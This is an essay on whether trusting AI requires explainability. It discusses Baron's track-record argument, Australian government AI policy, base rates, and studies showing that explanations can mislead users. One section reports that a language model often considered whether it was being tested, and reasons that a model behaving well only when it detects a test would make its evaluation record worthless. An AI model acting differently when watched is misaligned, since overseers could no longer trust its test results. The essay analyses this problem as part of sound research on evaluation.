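Rutledge pointed out that the policy asked for the government's *use* of AI, rather than the AI itself, to be explainable to the public. Baron doubted that the two could be separated so easily. If a department uses an opaque system to calculate someone's welfare debt, it can only explain that the AI calculated it, and the person can't do much with that explanation.

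Explanations could raise public trust without being necessary for it, so the policy doesn't depend on the claim Baron rejects. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable AI systems were and how much users trusted them. That gives the government some reason to expect explanations to raise trust, though it doesn't show that the extra trust is deserved.

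Baron also suggests a better reason for the policy. It may be reasonable to rely on inscrutable systems now, but a society that insisted on understanding them might be morally healthier, even if less efficient. Explainability would then be a political goal, whether or not trust requires it.

The government has since revised the policy, and Version 2.0 of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. It still aims to strengthen public trust, which the Australian Government's *Policy aims* page links to transparency, accountability and risk-based oversight. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's summary of the changes (DTA, 2026), agencies must keep an internal register of the AI uses the policy covers, name an accountable owner for each one and assess its impact before deployment. They must also give staff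 and the public a way to report safety concerns. APS Academy, the public service's training body, notes that agencies must review their public statements about AI at least once a year. The first new requirement began on 15 June 2026, and the rest were due to start in December 2026.

Most of these measures concern the conduct of officials, which is where Baron thinks strong trust belongs. But agencies must still assess their uses of AI against Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which include "transparency and explainability".

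## Is a good track record enough to trust a system nobody can explain?

Both moderate kinds of trust include reliance. If nobody could reasonably rely on a system without an explanation, nobody could reasonably trust it in either of those ways. Baron's third premise therefore requires that something other than an explanation can justify reliance, and Baron proposes past performance.

In the ABC interview, Baron makes his case with the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and the system names a disease. Whether the doctor should believe it depends on how accurate the system is, and on whether it stays accurate across very different cases, such as patients in America, Australia and Europe. Researchers can measure both without looking inside the system, by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases people actually have.

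### The alien recipe device

Rutledge asked whether someone must at least be able to explain the system. A driver may not know how her car works, but engineers do. The car isn't explainable *in practice* for her, since she can't explain it herself, but it is explainable *in principle*, since someone could.

Baron thinks relying on a system requires neither an explanation of it nor knowing that someone else has one. Suppose you find an alien object in a field, and it gives you recipes. After using it for a long time, you discover that it is extremely good at matching your tastes. Baron sees nothing wrong with relying on it, even if explaining it were impossible in principle. An explanation, or knowing that someone else had one, would only encourage you to rely on it. In the same way, a good review may encourage you to eat at a restaurant, but you don't need one if you have eaten there fifty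 times.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Alex London. London points out that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work. He concludes that where that theory is missing, putting explanation ahead of accuracy can harm patients, because a less accurate system will miss more diseases.

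The recipe device is an unusually easy case, though. You test it yourself by tasting every meal, so you soon find out about a mistake, and the mistake ruins only a dinner. A hospital may learn of a wrong diagnosis months later, after serious harm, and the people who tested the system probably tested it on another hospital's patients. Even with the recipes, your enjoyment is evidence only about taste, and wouldn't reveal that the food was slowly making you ill.

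So the example supports Baron's general claim that reliance doesn't always require explanation, but it is little help in deciding how good a track record a hospital should ask for.

### Fan's objection and Robertson's reply

Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson, Fan holds that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Even moderate trust in an opaque system would then be inappropriate, which contradicts Baron's third premise. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks.

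As Robertson describes it, Baron's claim is that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system "given a sound inductive basis". This condition makes the claim harder to refute. Baron can accept the serious worry that opacity makes it difficult to tell whether the basis is sound, and withhold trust from the systems it affects. To reject the premise, a critic has to show that opacity disqualifies a system even when the evidence of its performance is as strong as it could be.

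It seems hard to show that moderate trust requires explainability. If a hospital had checked a system for twenty years on every kind of patient it treats, it is unclear what an explanation would add to a doctor's right to stop questioning the system. Strong trust may need more, but Baron has already set it aside for AI. Robertson therefore seems right that trust does not always require explainability.

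Koskinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, argues that scientists depend on results they can't check themselves, and that they do this by trusting people who can take responsibility for their work. An AI system can't take responsibility, so in Koskinen's view scientists can only rely on it, not trust it, and because the system is opaque, their reliance is "blind".

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between responsible agents, but denies that opacity stops people from taking responsibility for what an AI system does. Peters also thinks Koskinen overlooks similarities between opaque machines and opaque humans. A laboratory that tests a system carefully, publishes its error rates and answers for the results does seem to take responsibility. Koskinen's worry is stronger when nobody has done these things.

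### When the record stops applying

The more practical difficulty is in generalizing from the track record. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic tool on 1,000 patients and it correctly diagnoses 950 of them. The margin of error is small, about 1.4 percentage points either way, but it applies only to patients drawn from the same population.

Suppose also that the hospital has two kinds of scanner. The tool is correct on 98% of images from the newer scanner and 68% of those from the older one. A second hospital, which mostly has older scanners, adopts the tool because of its record.

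| | Correct on newer scanner | Correct on older scanner | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 882 of 900 | 68 of 100 | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Second hospital | 196 of 200 | 544 of 800 | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

The tool is the same at both hospitals. Testing it on another 10,000 patients at the first hospital would make the 95% figure more precise, but the figure would still be wrong for the second.

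Baron can reply that the standard in the interview includes accuracy under changing circumstances. The first hospital could have found the weakness from outputs alone by sorting its results by scanner. But someone has to think of sorting them that way, and with an opaque system it is hard to know which conditions matter. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Few testers would have thought to test with the moon, but they might have if they had known that the software responded mainly to a glowing disc of roughly the right colour.

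Explanations can therefore help people judge how far a record extends, but other things can help too. Buijsman describes computational reliabilism, a position developed by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, on which a system's reliability depends on expert knowledge and sound methods as well as measured accuracy. A program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a technical test but would still fail this standard, because experts have good reason to think that face shape doesn't indicate criminality. This position seems better than trusting the record alone, and it still leaves the system opaque.

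Some failures have nothing to do with opacity. Imagine a tool that is right about 95% of sick people and 95% of healthy people, wherever anyone uses it. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, 95% of its positive results are correct. If a health service uses it to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, it correctly flags 95 of those 100 and wrongly flags 495 healthy people. Only about 16% of its positive results are then correct, though its overall accuracy is still 95%. A doctor who trusted positive results from the screening programme as much as those from the clinic would be badly mistaken, and a perfect explanation of how the tool works wouldn't correct her, because she needs to know how common the disease is.

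### Models that can recognise a test

Reasoning from tests to ordinary use also assumes that a system behaves the same way in both. That is safe enough for a tool that reads scans, which cannot tell a test image from a real patient's, but less safe for advanced language models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a model often considered that it might be in a test.

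Baron doesn't raise this problem in the interview, where his examples are diagnostic tools and alien recipes, but it bears directly on the track-record argument. A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. The finding therefore doesn't show that the model's test results were misleading, but it does weaken the usual reason for assuming they weren't.

A model with a perfect test record might behave well everywhere, or it might behave well only when it detects a test. If it can detect every test, both hypotheses predict a perfect record, so 10,000 clean results don't change the odds between them. If it misses some tests, only those tests help tell the hypotheses apart, so adding more tests of a kind it can detect doesn't help.

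Records from ordinary use are better evidence than test results, but a developer can't collect them before release, and a model might also respond to signs that someone is monitoring it. Investigators could also look for evidence inside the model. Explanation comes closest to being necessary for reliance here, because the outputs people can safely collect may not show whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Even so, investigators might only need to find out whether detecting a test changes the model's behaviour, which is much less than a full explanation of its outputs.

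### What explanations do to people's trust

If explanation merely promotes reliance, it matters how much it does so and whether people rely on the right outputs. Baron's own empirical work on this is a user study, conducted with colleagues, on explainable AI and the stakes of medical decisions.

The average effect on trust seems to be small. Atf and Lewis found a positive correlation of only about 0.2. They call this "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results, and "weak" seems more accurate, since it corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also varied a lot between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

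A small average effect could also hide a harmful one. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia found that AI explanations helped laypeople diagnose skin disease when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts tended to defer to the AI's advice even when incorrect, while clinicians were more likely to notice its mistakes. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, and people relied on the AI more when the explanation came first.

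*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a patient who reads an AI's polished explanation of a wrong diagnosis and arrives convinced of it. The doctor then has to work out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of the AI's answer. In Baron's terms, the patient has perceived understanding without genuine understanding.

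These findings fit Baron's claim that explanations promote reliance, but they make the benefit look doubtful. If an explanation raises people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, it doesn't help them tell which is which. A fluent paragraph about a skin lesion may also have little to do with what caused the model's output. The study is therefore better evidence about persuasive explanations than about the complete lists of causes that Baron wants.

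Another experiment points the other way. Nicolas Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either answers alone or answers with explanations. Buijsman reports that the people who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more. They relied on it just as much after its accuracy dropped, and those who had relied on it most while it was accurate did worst overall.

This result raises a difficulty for trust understood as an unquestioning attitude. Baron thinks evidence of good performance over time can justify that attitude. That may be true when someone first adopts it, but a person who has stopped asking questions is less likely to notice when the evidence changes. One solution is to divide the work, so that a doctor can stop questioning the system if someone else at the hospital keeps checking its results.

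### Reasons for explanation other than trust

Buijsman mainly argues that an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and people are bad at judging when to follow a machine. In a study by Max Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them.

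People can also follow a system too readily. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters given a system that was 85% accurate did worse overall than those given one that was 75% accurate. The first group spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, apparently because the better system had made them less careful.

Buijsman expects explanations to help with both problems, but accepts that the evidence is limited. In most experiments, lists of important features or counterfactual explanations made little or no difference to how well people used a system. Participants in such studies also got no better at predicting what the system would do. Buijsman infers that the explanations failed to produce understanding, so we can't learn much from these experiments about what understanding would do. That reading is fair,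 and in a few studies, explanations designed for the specific task did reduce overreliance. Buijsman's reading also means that the case for requiring explanations rests partly on methods that don't exist yet.

His argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. A person can agree with all the facts a bank used and still object to how it reasoned from them, but only if they know the reasoning. A good track record doesn't help someone who received one of the wrong decisions. This reason for explaining decisions holds even if nobody's trust depends on the explanation.

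Buijsman doesn't conclude that high-stakes decisions must exclude opaque systems. If one still produced better results after allowing for all these problems, there would be no objection to it on grounds of outcomes. Buijsman's proposal is to keep the AI's output separate from the final decision, so that people can explain the decision without explaining the AI. Three examples show how this might work:

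- A system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests, and doctors base the diagnosis on tests they understand.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a patient for follow-up.
- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly, and an employee assesses all the others without AI assistance.

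In the insurance case, a person makes every rejection and can give reasons for it. A bank could do the same with loans by approving the clearest applications automatically and passing Sara's to an employee who never sees the score. Sara could then challenge the employee's reasons.

Some complaints would remain, though, because the opaque model would still determine who got a loan at once and who faced closer examination. If it sent Black applicants to an employee more often than white applicants with the same finances, Alex would have a grievance even if the employee treated him fairly. Buijsman says approved claims don't need to be contestable, but that overlooks the people who would compare their treatment with the automatic approvals. The bank could check its records for such a pattern, but it couldn't explain Alex's own referral without explaining the model.

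In the ABC interview, Rutledge worried that people who got used to trusting AI without explanations might start to accept unexplained decisions from governments too. Baron suspected the reverse, that living with governments and corporations too complex to understand has prepared people to accept AI on the same terms. He thinks this habit gets us into trouble, and he suggested in reply that a society might do better to insist on understanding its systems.

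If a society insisted on understanding, a good record would no longer be enough, and people would leave the alien device in the field however good its recipes were. This standard would rule out much besides AI, so a society would probably have to apply it selectively, perhaps starting with decisions about welfare and loans. It might also lose less efficiency than Baron expects. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for a clear trade-off between AI models' explainability and accuracy and did not find one.
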